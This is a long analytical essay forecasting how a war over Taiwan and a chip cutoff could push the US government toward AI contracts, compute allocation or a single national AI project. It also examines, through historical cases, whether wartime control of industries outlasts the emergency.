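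The rule restricts AI chips less than it might seem, because AI processors don't always use the newest process. The GB300 dies made in Arizona don't, for example, although Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system needs a 3-nanometer process. Taiwan's leaders still have a reason to keep the gap, because they would worry that Americans had less reason to defend the island if the best chips came from Arizona.

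### The argument over disabling the fabs

In 2021 two American academics, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed in the US Army War College's journal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They also proposed plans to evacuate its most skilled engineers. They reasoned that China would gain less from conquest if it could not capture a working chip industry. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, said in 2023 that the United States would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. That year Congressman Seth Moulton mentioned blowing up the plants as one idea under discussion, and Taiwan's defense minister answered that his forces would not tolerate it.

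There is little sign that Beijing wants Taiwan's fabs enough to be deterred by losing them, given the proposed ban on foreign foundries. Supporters of threatening to destroy the fabs assume that it does. Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, told legislators in 2022 that there was no need to plan for bombing the fabs or evacuating engineers, because the plants could not run without foreign suppliers. A public American threat to destroy Taiwan's most valuable company would also hardly encourage Taiwanese people to keep fighting.

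It may also be possible to disable Taiwan's chip factories without bombing them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, had reassured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable those in Taiwan. ASML could also stop providing the regular servicing and parts that the machines need.

Whether the fabs' machines are wrecked matters for AI mainly because it affects how long a chip cutoff would last. If a blockade ended after three months, intact fabs could slowly restart once power and materials returned. Replacing wrecked machines would take years. Governments would have to decide early in an invasion whether to wreck them, and nobody has publicly settled whether that decision would belong to Taipei, TSMC, Washington or The Hague. Evacuating employees could help rebuild the industry elsewhere, but TSMC has tens of thousands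 of them in Taiwan, and planes could take only a small fraction.

### What allied governments could hold back

**Japan** makes most of the world's photoresists and much of the equipment that fabs need. Since July 2023 exporters have needed licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labor, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip materials to South Korea, a friendly country, and the two did not settle the matter until 2023. A law from the 1973 oil crisis lets ministers direct the sale of scarce goods inside Japan. They used it in March 2020 to buy masks from manufacturers and send them to Hokkaido. They could try to apply it to chip materials, though it was meant for household goods.

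South Korea's two powers matter more for AI because its companies make most of the fast memory in AI processors. The trade minister can restrict exports when a trading partner is at war, and a war over Taiwan would clearly meet that condition. The price stabilization law lets the government tell producers how much to make and where to send it, for up to five months at a time. The government used this power for masks in 2020 and for urea, which diesel trucks need to run cleanly, in 2021. To use it for memory, Seoul would have to show that prices were soaring and the public was being harmed, which would be easier for ordinary memory than for the kind in AI processors.

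The Dutch government's most important power is export licensing for ASML's machines and some of their spare parts and software. Its licensing decisions could determine how quickly new fabs in Arizona, Japan or South Korea opened. It could also use the Goods Availability Act, but the law's first use, on Nexperia, brought quick retaliation. The EU could issue priority orders if member governments declared a crisis stage.

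The **United Kingdom** matters because of its AI labs, above all Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, including ones that requisition property, before Parliament votes on them. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 unless ministers renew them. The act covers a war only if it threatens serious damage to Britain's security, so a war that Britain stayed out of might not qualify. Ministers could also use the National Security and Investment Act of 2021 to block or set conditions on the sale of a British AI company. Neither law would give them control of Google's data centers in the United States.

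### One month of processors and three governments

In this hypothetical example, China is blockading Taiwan but planes still fly. Three governments want the 40,000 AI processors that TSMC and its partners can finish for Nvidia each month. Each processor needs eight stacks of memory from South Korea, or 320,000 stacks a month in total.

- The Pentagon places a rated order with Nvidia for 30,000.
- Taiwan's government wants 10,000 for its armed forces and hospitals, and refuses export permits for that many.
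- South Korea wants 6,000 for its own data centers, and is ready to hold back memory to get them.

The claims add up to 46,000, which is 6,000 more than the plants can make.

The rated order binds Nvidia, an American company, but not TSMC's plants in Taiwan. It only requires Nvidia to put the Pentagon ahead of its other customers when allocating the chips that leave the island. Taiwan keeps its 10,000 chips, so the other 30,000 all go to the Pentagon and South Korea gets none.

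South Korea's order first applies to the next month's output. South Korea withholds 30 percent of the memory, or 96,000 stacks, which leaves 224,000, enough for 28,000 processors. Taiwan again keeps 10,000 processors, leaving 18,000 for the Pentagon. South Korea still has no processors, and its 96,000 stacks remain in a warehouse.

| Processors per month | First month | Second month | With a deal |
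|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 40,000 | 28,000 | 40,000 |
| Taiwan | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Pentagon | 30,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Labs and cloud companies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a deal, Washington would give up 6,000 processors to avoid losing 12,000. Officials would probably see this quickly, and they could start negotiations from the Pentagon's existing supply agreement with Seoul.

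Export controls would give Washington more leverage than rated orders. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American equipment or software, so it could forbid TSMC to ship to a South Korean buyer. But it could not use those rules to make TSMC ship to the Pentagon, and a ban would give Seoul a reason to withhold more memory chips.

If Taiwan refused the permits, Nvidia would have to tell the Pentagon that its order would be late. If a South Korean customer sued Nvidia for sending processors to the Pentagon instead, the Defense Production Act would protect Nvidia in an American court, but a South Korean judge would not have to recognize that protection.

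The memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung could also face pressure from Beijing. In April 2026 China issued a regulation that gives officials broad powers to investigate and punish foreign companies over supply chains. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council warned of a legal "compliance trap" and of danger to business staff in China, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan warns of 'compliance trap' as China enacts supply chain security regulation* (2026). The two memory makers would have the same problem, because sending memory to fill a Pentagon order could put their Chinese plants and staff at risk.

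## Contracts, directed compute or takeover: what control of the labs would look like

After securing what chips it could from abroad, Washington would still have to decide how to deal with the American companies that use them. It could buy more from the labs, divide up their computing power, or gather the best researchers and machines into one government-run project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists three ways to organize such a project: nationalize the existing developers, build a separate government one, or form a public-private partnership. It adds that a successful project would probably have to stop unauthorized development elsewhere, so taking over a single lab would not be enough.

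### A week at the lab

A hypothetical lab has 3,000 employees and access to 900,000 H100 equivalents one year after chip shipments from Taiwan stop. Before the war, it used half of its chips to serve customers and half for research and training. All the numbers are invented.

| Use of the lab's chips | Expanded contracts | Allocation | One project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and protected civilian work | 50,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
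| Paying customers | 425,000 | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| The lab's own research and training | 425,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Joint training with other labs | 0 | 0 | 450,000 |

Under expanded contracts, a lab's week looks much like it does in peacetime. The Pentagon rents 50,000 chips at $4 per chip-hour, or $33.6 million a week. On Monday an officer asks for help translating intercepted radio traffic, and engineers with security clearances start on it. On Wednesday the lab's lawyers argue with the Pentagon's lawyers over which uses the contract allows. On Thursday an engineer stationed in Hawaii learns that a team of analysts gave up on the model after one serious mistake, and she spends the day showing them how to check its work. On Friday the lab launches a product for accountants without asking anyone in government.

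Under allocation, the lab reports to the Commerce Department on Monday how it used its chips the week before. The department has reserved 300,000 of them for the military, hospitals and power companies, and has capped research and training at 200,000. The researchers had planned a training run on 400,000 chips for 60 days. Using all 200,000 chips, the run would take 120 days and stop every other experiment, so on Tuesday they argue about it and shelve it. On Wednesday the sales team decides which customers to cut back, because officials don't ration individual users. On Thursday an inspector compares the lab's logs with its electricity bills. On Friday the lab applies for next quarter's allotment and asks for more than it needs, and the official who reviews the application assumes the request is inflated.

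In a single project, 400 of a lab's 3,000 employees would move to a guarded site, where they would leave their phones at the gate and work with people who had been at rival labs a month earlier. Code written for Google's chips would need weeks of work before it ran well on Nvidia's. A board would vote on the next training run, and the run could be delayed if a researcher objected that the last model had behaved strangely in tests. The other 2,600 employees would stay at the old office and keep last year's model running for far fewer customers.

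In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a government AGI project to have a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or wise. She would have Congress give a board legal power to approve or block new training runs, and would let technical staff dispute a decision through a representative who keeps them anonymous.

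By allocating computing power, the government could create a single AI project without seizing any lab. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In the invented lab, officials would only have to lower the research cap from 200,000 chips to almost nothing.

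### The case for a takeover

Aschenbrenner relies most heavily on the argument about secrecy. He thinks China could steal a lab's methods and model weights, and that no private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage effort. Others share part of this worry. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND and found no company at level three, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent theft by a determined state.

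Government help is far from a takeover, though. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told agencies to guard frontier models and data centers while deepening their partnerships with the companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The record of the agencies that would have to protect the project is not reassuring either. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

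The case for pooling the labs' chips is stronger after a cutoff than before one. Five labs used about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If each put a fifth of its share into its largest training run, the average run would use 240,000 chips, while a merged project using the same fraction could put 1.2 million into one run. With no new chips coming, merging is almost the only way to make a run five times larger. But the chips sit in many data centers and come in several designs, so it would take the merged team some time to be able to use them all at once. A pool would also give China fewer targets to find, and a war would remove much of China's reason to hold back from the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

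For many uses, the armed forces care more about reliability than about having the best model, but the blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks small advantages in capability matter a great deal in cyberwarfare. He also expects a model that the government extracts from an unwilling lab to fall behind competing commercial models within a quarter. A military that wanted to stay ahead would therefore need a steady supply of new models, which is a reason to want influence over the lab itself.

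Aschenbrenner also thinks it absurd to let a chief executive or a nonprofit board control what he expects to become the most powerful military weapon. The journalist Spencer Ackerman reaches a similar conclusion from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. His argument would apply with or without a war over Taiwan, so it supports a takeover but not the forecast that war would cause one.

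Public support for wartime control of the labs is uncertain. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. These are peacetime answers about regulation. Voters who want AI to slow down might welcome limits on training and still dislike a secret project to build stronger models faster. An attack that killed American sailors could change their minds within days, but no poll can establish that in advance.

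### What a takeover could break

The best argument against coercion is jhallard's account of how a lab works. There is no fixed recipe for a frontier model. Researchers make expensive guesses under time pressure, and much of what they know is in their heads, so a government can't seize it along with the files. Meta hired top researchers from rival labs on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still hadn't caught up with those labs when he wrote.

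He then imagines the government forcing a lab to retrain its model to remove some of its refusals. The lab complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual because staff stop staying late and write memos to protect themselves. Within a month, three or four important researchers leave. Investors lower the company's valuation, it can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in exchange for board seats. Officials then control a lab that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment without data, but each step is plausible on its own.

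A war with China would weaken the threat of researchers quitting in two ways. Patriotic researchers might work harder, as physicists did for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Those who quit would also struggle to find another lab with spare chips, whereas in peacetime a rival would quickly hire them. jhallard's own objection may matter more in the long run. Labs are trying to automate their research, and a company run by fifteen executives and a lot of software would be much easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. On that view, a government that waited would gain control more easily, but it might have to act sooner in a war.

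A takeover would also involve enormous sums. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the biggest American technology companies are spending about 2 percent of GDP, some $670 billion, on computing clusters this year. A government that took over a lab would also have to decide what to do about its debts and contracts. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Someone would have to pay or default on the non-cancellable part, roughly $414 billion, and the creditors would include the cloud companies the military also needs.

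Buying shares would be cheaper. Trump told Time that he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He mentioned Intel as a model. The government bought about 9.9 percent of that company for $8.9 billion and got no board seat. A stake like that gives the government a claim on profits and some informal influence, but managers still decide what to train.

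Foreign employees and investors would complicate any takeover. Labs employ many people on visas, and security clearance requirements would separate them from their colleagues. Sovereign funds from Singapore and the Gulf have also invested in American labs. A seizure would hurt those investors when Washington wanted their governments' help with shipping and fuel.

The government might struggle to run an AI project during a war over Taiwan, because the same officials would be trying to keep ships, ammunition and fuel moving. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government would be late and clumsy, and recalls that Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to work on the chain reaction, but he treats this as a delay on the way to a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists just to study how the government could set up and secure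 such a project.

Recent experience supports the doubts. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model, after Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned that users might get around the model's safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, officials, intelligence agencies and companies improvised the decision, and it was unclear who had the authority to make it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc."

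### Why contracts may be enough

Companies want the government's business, and Tucker also reports that technology firms were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming. Even the Anthropic dispute led to a deal of sorts. After the Pentagon had called Anthropic a risk, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the National Security Agency keep using the company's model, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, which relays a New York Times report from May. A planned contract would bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data, and the White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other AI companies. The government accepted a limit resembling one the Pentagon had rejected because it wanted the model.

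The government's most pressing shortage is also of computing capacity to run models, which taking over a lab would do little to fix. Key4biz describes a confidential $9 billion request for chips, made because the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not run the latest models on their classified networks. Even with the money, Amazon and other suppliers would need a long time to build the facilities, because the chips need a great deal of electricity, liquid cooling and tighter security than commercial data centers have.

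In a May letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), also asked for a "strategic compute" reserve under government control, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. One existing example is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. OpenAI would benefit from a reserve, since its models would run on it. The comparison with oil is loose because chips lose value as better ones appear, which is presumably why he wants the supply to be "refreshable." Still, a reserve built before a war would give officials less reason to take chips from private companies during one.

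A long war would weaken this argument for contracts. China would adapt to whatever the American models could do, and the military would then want new models, which would require training runs as well as classified data centers.

Opponents of nationalization also appeal to history. The online essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that electricity, steel and computing all became essential to military power while the government remained a customer. The think tank R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every technological revolution brings calls for political control, always with the same arguments. Both count against the idea that governments inevitably take over important technologies. But during the Korean War, the steel mills stayed private while officials decided how much metal each buyer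 got. The history is therefore about as consistent with government allocation as with ordinary contracts.

The Cairo Review settles on a similar middle course, in which labs stay private, do classified work and give the government priority in a crisis. That seems the most likely form of control in a war that lasts more than a few weeks. The labs' owners would keep their shares, and researchers could still quit.

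### The war might slow AI instead

Aschenbrenner's project needs Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and it needs a trillion-dollar cluster to be built in record time. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips, so even if Congress appropriated the money, there would be little to buy with it. The emergency that is supposed to prompt a national project could therefore make his version of it impossible.

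Frontier development could also slow for other reasons. The $670 billion of construction depends on confident investors, and a crash would leave some projects half-built. Arms factories, power companies and new chip plants would compete for electrical equipment and skilled workers. Allocation would slow development further, as in the invented lab, where research lost more than half its chips even though no official wanted slower AI.

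Washington might also leave the labs alone. During the war with Iran, the administration used the Defense Production Act for energy and munitions but never to compel a lab. A president facing empty missile stocks and a tanker shortage might be satisfied with a few larger AI contracts. Market conditions would then make it hard for labs to grow, but the resulting slowdown would not count as wartime control, and a forecast of control would have been wrong.

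The war could speed up military uses of AI while slowing the development of new models. With fewer chips, researchers would have more reason to make existing models run on less computing power, and engineers might spend their time adapting them for cyber defense or logistics. A government could also slow frontier training deliberately, to save chips or because a model had alarmed officials. Trump has rejected calls to slow down, so a deliberate US slowdown would require him to change his mind, a different president or a veto-proof majority in Congress.

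### What would decide between them

| Condition | Expanded contracts | Allocation | One project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the war | Weeks | Many months | Years |
| Chip loss | Exports slow but continue | Exports stop | Exports stop and no replacement is in sight |
| Lead over China | Comfortable | Narrowing | Officials think China may overtake |
| Labs' response | Most cooperate | They cannot agree on who gives up chips | The lab with the best model refuses, and no rival can replace it |

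The size of the chip loss would be the easiest condition to observe, because it would affect whether the Pentagon could still rent the compute it needed. Government allocation of compute would become likely once military orders displaced so many customers that hospitals, banks and power companies started asking for protected shares.

If the American lead over China shrank, officials would want to pool everything, but a botched merger would also be more dangerous. jhallard put the lead at about seven months in early 2026. If combining the labs delayed work by six months, almost all of that lead would be gone before the project trained anything. Even Belfield, who favors a joint project of the United States and its allies, would start with a pilot and add the remaining projects later, and he expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build.

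A lab's refusal would matter only if it had something nobody else could supply, because otherwise the Pentagon could turn to another vendor, as it did in February 2026. Even if one lab had an indispensable model, officials would probably try money and pressure before sending soldiers. They could give more chips to a cooperative rival, or wait until the lab needed a loan and ask for board seats in return. A new board could replace the chief executive within a week, though the researchers could still quit.

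## Whether control would outlast the emergency

If the US government took control of computing power or AI labs during a war over Taiwan, it would have to decide afterwards how much control to give back. The best-known argument that it would keep much of it comes from Robert Higgs, a libertarian economic historian who has spent much of his career studying how the American government grew.

### The ratchet thesis and its critics

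*Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (Higgs, 1985) divides a crisis into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, a retreat, and normal growth again. Higgs argues that government does retreat, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis, and that the gap lasts indefinitely.

Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and grows 2 percent a year. After ten years without a crisis, it would reach 122. With a crisis, it jumps to 250 and falls back to 150 by year ten. The ratchet is the 28 points above the trend, not the 50 points above the starting level. If the index then stayed at 150, the trend would catch up within eleven years and the ratchet would be gone. The same test applies to AI. Governments were already adding rules for labs in peacetime, so a rule that survived a war would support the ratchet thesis only if it would not have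 been adopted without the war.

Higgs focuses on how many economic decisions officials can make rather than how much they spend. Hiring volunteer soldiers at market wages costs a government more than drafting them, but only the draft gives it new authority.

He argues that governments expand their authority in a crisis because orders hide costs that taxes would reveal. If the Pentagon outbids everyone for computing time, the whole price appears in its budget. If it uses a rated order, the customers who lose their chips bear part of the cost, and nobody adds it up. In his account, governments give up only some of this authority afterward because people learn from the experience. Officials get better at running the controls, some companies profit from them, and the public sees that the worst warnings did not come true, so voters tolerate more control in the next crisis.

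The strongest empirical criticism comes from Holcombe's *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993), which examines American spending since 1800. In the raw figures, spending seems to ratchet up after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Once Holcombe removes war-related spending and adjusts for how each year's figure depends on the last, only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression clearly remain. Both came close to the time in the early twentieth century when federal spending began to grow faster anyway, so they may reflect that change in the trend rather than the effects of the crises.

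Other tests have had conflicting results. *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.* (Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, 2016) finds a clear ratchet after the Second World War. Federal revenue rose from 7.2 percent of GDP in 1939 to 19.6 percent in 1943, then stayed between 14.5 and about 18 percent. The new taxes helped pay for larger social programs that voters had wanted since the Depression. But *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016), which covers 70 countries between 1966 and 2010, finds that crises had mostly insignificant effects on the size and scope of government. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation ten years later. The study looked at economic crises, though, and a war might have different effects.

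The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* that the ratchet theory, as lawyers apply it to constitutional rights, has no mechanism that would let powers rise but keep them from falling. Higgs proposes learning as such a mechanism, but he admits that a backlash could outweigh it and leaves the question to historians.

Robert Higgs has a fair reply to the spending studies. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, published by the Independent Institute, he maintains that essential parts of the ratchet lie outside conventional economic research. A law requires no spending while nobody uses it. Congress gave Woodrow Wilson power over gold and foreign exchange in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and Franklin Roosevelt used the same act to close the country's banks in March 1933. Spending data would not show that this power had lasted. Higgs's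 reply also makes his thesis harder to prove wrong, which is a good reason to look at individual cases.

### Railroads after 1918

Wilson took over the railroads on December 28, 1917, when they could not handle wartime traffic. This was seizure, the strongest form of government control, applied to an entire industry. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* puts the system at about 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers. The U.S. Congress (1918) then authorized Wilson to guarantee the owners compensation equal to the railroads' average net operating income over the previous three years.

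William McAdoo, the treasury secretary and Wilson's son-in-law, ran the railroads for the government during World War I. As he was leaving that job, he asked Congress to extend federal control by five years. He had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 and argued that a proper plan for the whole system would take longer than the law allowed, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. The railroad unions went further and campaigned in 1919 for permanent public ownership. The owners and many of the shippers who paid the higher wartime rates wanted the railroads returned to private control.

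The law let federal control of the railroads last until 21 months after a peace treaty. The government returned them on March 1, 1920, sixteen months after the armistice. The Senate had not yet approved a treaty, so the 21 months had not begun. Wilson had set the date himself, and the Transportation Act became law two days before it. The decision was therefore mostly political. The owners had kept their title throughout, the guaranteed payments were an obvious expense, and few voters outside the unions saw a reason to continue.

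The railroads did not return to the rules of 1916, though. The 1920 act gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, their peacetime regulator, more power over rates and set up a federal board for labor disputes. The wartime agency went on settling accounts until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

Martorelli (2024) points out that the federal government did not run the railroads in World War II as it had in World War I. It did seize them for about three weeks beginning in December 1943, during a labor dispute, but it left the companies to operate them.

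### Radio: the Navy loses a monopoly

The Navy took control of American radio stations on April 7, 1917, the day after the country entered World War I. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, had already asked Congress to let the government buy all commercial stations. During the war he went ahead and bought most of the coastal ones, largely from the American Marconi company, which British Marconi controlled.

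In December 1918, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked a House committee to make the Navy's control of radio permanent. Howeth (1963), a Navy officer, describes in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* how Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused Daniels of using public money to buy stations after the committee had declined to approve the purchase. Marconi led the opposition, with support from engineers and amateur operators. The midterm elections had just given both chambers to the Republicans, who favored private business, and on January 16, 1919, the committee unanimously shelved the bill. The government returned the stations that were still privately owned to their owners on March 1, 1920.

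But the Navy got much of what it wanted by other means. British Marconi was trying to buy exclusive use of General Electric's alternator, then the best machine for transatlantic radio. Without issuing an order, naval officers appealed to the patriotism of GE's directors, asking them to refuse and to start an American radio company instead. Howeth (1963) reports in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* that the resulting company, RCA, had to have American citizens as directors and officers. Foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of its stock, and an admiral sat in on board meetings to present the government's views.

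Government ownership also had a small lasting effect. Because the Navy owned most of the coastal stations, Congress allowed it in 1920 to carry private messages for two years where commercial service was lacking. Congress extended this permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

### Rubber plants that nobody was ready to buy

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. That loss was even more sudden than the chip cutoff in the forecast. The government spent about $700 million on synthetic rubber plants, owned them, and paid rubber, oil and chemical companies to run them.

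Cheaper natural rubber came back after the war, and the companies did not much want to buy plants that might lose money. Congress feared another cutoff, so the Rubber Act of 1948 kept a reserve of government capacity and let officials require manufacturers to use some synthetic rubber. President Truman recommended selling the plants in early 1950, but the Korean War broke out that summer, natural rubber prices soared, and the government restarted idle plants.

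By 1953 the case for selling the synthetic rubber plants was stronger. Rubber made by a new process at about 5°C gave tire treads that outlasted natural rubber, so the plants were worth owning. The Eisenhower administration also wanted the government out of the business. Smaller tire makers worried that the big companies would buy the plants and deprive them of rubber, and the disposal law of 1953 required officials to consider competition as well as price. Private companies bought most of the plants in 1955, under contracts that obliged them to keep the plants able to make rubber for ten years.

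Government control thus lasted a decade after the fighting, through three changes in the market and a second war. Officials were not especially attached to it, but they could not sell the plants on acceptable terms until synthetic rubber could compete.

### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government sole ownership of fissionable material and of the plants that made it in quantity. It also made information about nuclear weapons and materials secret from the moment anyone produced it, under a category called restricted data. Few people in Washington wanted private ownership. The argument was over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and the scientists who lobbied for civilians won. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants in January 1947.

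Companies had little reason to object to government control of nuclear technology at first because it had no commercial market. That changed as reactors that could generate electricity came closer to being practical. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission let teams of electric utilities and chemical companies study some of its reactor data. After the Soviet nuclear tests of 1949 and 1953, secrecy no longer protected an American monopoly, and Britain was already building a reactor that would supply power. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and he supported opening the industry at home.

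Democrats who favored public power fought the change, arguing that private utilities would profit from technology taxpayers had paid for. Their Senate filibuster lasted 13 days in July 1954. The act that Eisenhower signed in August let companies own reactors under license, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. It has never given up control of weapons, and restricted data is still a legal category.

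So the government opened the part of the field where companies could earn money and kept the part where it was the only customer.

### Emergencies that nobody ends

A wartime president would almost certainly declare a national emergency, and these can last for decades. Four were still in force in 1976. Roosevelt had declared one in 1933 over the banks, Truman one in 1950 over Korea, and Nixon two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Together they kept hundreds of special powers available to presidents, who used them for other purposes.

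The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was Congress's attempt to stop this. It ended the powers that rested on the four old declarations, with effect from September 1978, when Roosevelt's was 45 years old. For new ones it set three conditions:

- The president must name the laws he intends to use.
- The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.
- Each chamber of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

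Congress could originally end a national emergency on its own. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of legislative veto, and since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. For decades Congress ignored its duty to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and 248 House members voted to override him, 38 short of the required two-thirds. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden had already announced that he would end it in May.

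When Trump declared the border emergency in February 2019, presidents had declared 58 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and 31 were still in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, and presidents were still renewing it annually 46 years later. These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreigners and have little effect on American companies.

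Long-lasting emergencies would weaken one proposed limit on the Defense Production Act (DPA). H.R. 7688 would tie Title I to a declared emergency or disaster, and an emergency over Taiwan could easily stay in force for a decade after a ceasefire. Under current law, a declared emergency also lets the president make large DPA loans without first notifying Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that the bill would remove this exception.

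### What made controls last

| | Railroads | Radio | Rubber | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal end date | Yes, but never reached | No fixed date | Yes, and Congress extended it | None |
| Who owned the assets | Shareholders | Mostly the Navy, on the coast | Government | Government |
| Secrecy | Little | Little | Little | Extreme |
| Permanent agency | No | The Navy | No | Atomic Energy Commission |
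| Companies that gained from control | Few | Few | Plant operators | Weapons contractors |
| Threat after the fighting | Weak | British dominance | Another cutoff | Soviet Union |
| Control after the war | 16 months | 16 months | 10 years | 9 years for reactors, permanent for weapons |

Four cases are too few to separate six possible causes, but the continuing threat fits them best. The threat was strong in the two cases where control lasted and weak in the two where it ended quickly. The Navy's fear of British dominance persuaded Congress to tolerate limits on foreign shareholders, but not to accept a monopoly.

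Government ownership delays the end of wartime control but doesn't determine whether it ends. The Navy owned most of the coastal radio stations and still lost its bid to keep control of radio. Ownership mattered more in synthetic rubber, where the government had to find buyers for its plants.

Having an agency in charge also does less to make control last than one might expect, since the Navy was as permanent as any agency. Unlike the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission had secrecy, and outsiders could not easily argue that it was wrong about matters they were not allowed to know.

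The legal end dates had little effect by themselves. An end date forces a vote, and the result follows what the affected companies, the president and the public already want. That is how price controls could end in 1953 while the DPA's priority ratings continued.

In each case, the government kept some power after it gave up direct control. It continued to regulate railroads and reactors, and in radio it kept a cap on foreign shareholders and a representative at board meetings. FEE's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), an essay by Higgs, finds more broadly that most wartime agencies closed after both world wars, but some of their powers moved into ordinary departments.

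### Five instruments in AI

Rated orders for computing time would almost certainly remain available, because priority ratings were part of ordinary defense contracts long before any AI crisis. They would matter much less once Taiwan's chips or replacements were arriving again, because a cloud company could then fill the Pentagon's order without taking processors from other customers. The main question would be whether officials kept rating contracts for AI research, which they had not done before the emergency.

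Compute allocation is the control most likely to end with the emergency. It would continually hurt some of the richest companies in the country, it depends on a finding that chips are scarce, and it would need a large staff to run. The government quickly ended metal rationing under the Controlled Materials Plan once the Korean War wound down. But if the war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, chips could stay scarce for years after the fighting stopped, and officials would still have a valid reason to ration them. Even after rationing ended, companies might still have to report who was using how many chips, since reporting is a small burden on them and officials would have built their plans around the data.

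Licensing of model releases would be the hardest wartime control to remove. A lab would need permission before publishing a model's weights or selling access to its strongest version. The export control law of 2018 has no expiry date, so a wartime rule based on it would last until it was repealed, and the Commerce Department already has the staff to run it. Large labs could accept a license that kept smaller rivals and free Chinese-style releases out of the market, and some would privately prefer it. A model that can find security flaws would also be just as dangerous after a ceasefire. AI could follow the path of nuclear power, where licensing replaced the government's monopoly in 1954. But many countries were already discussing rules for model releases before any war, so a surviving license would be weak evidence that the war had permanently expanded government control.

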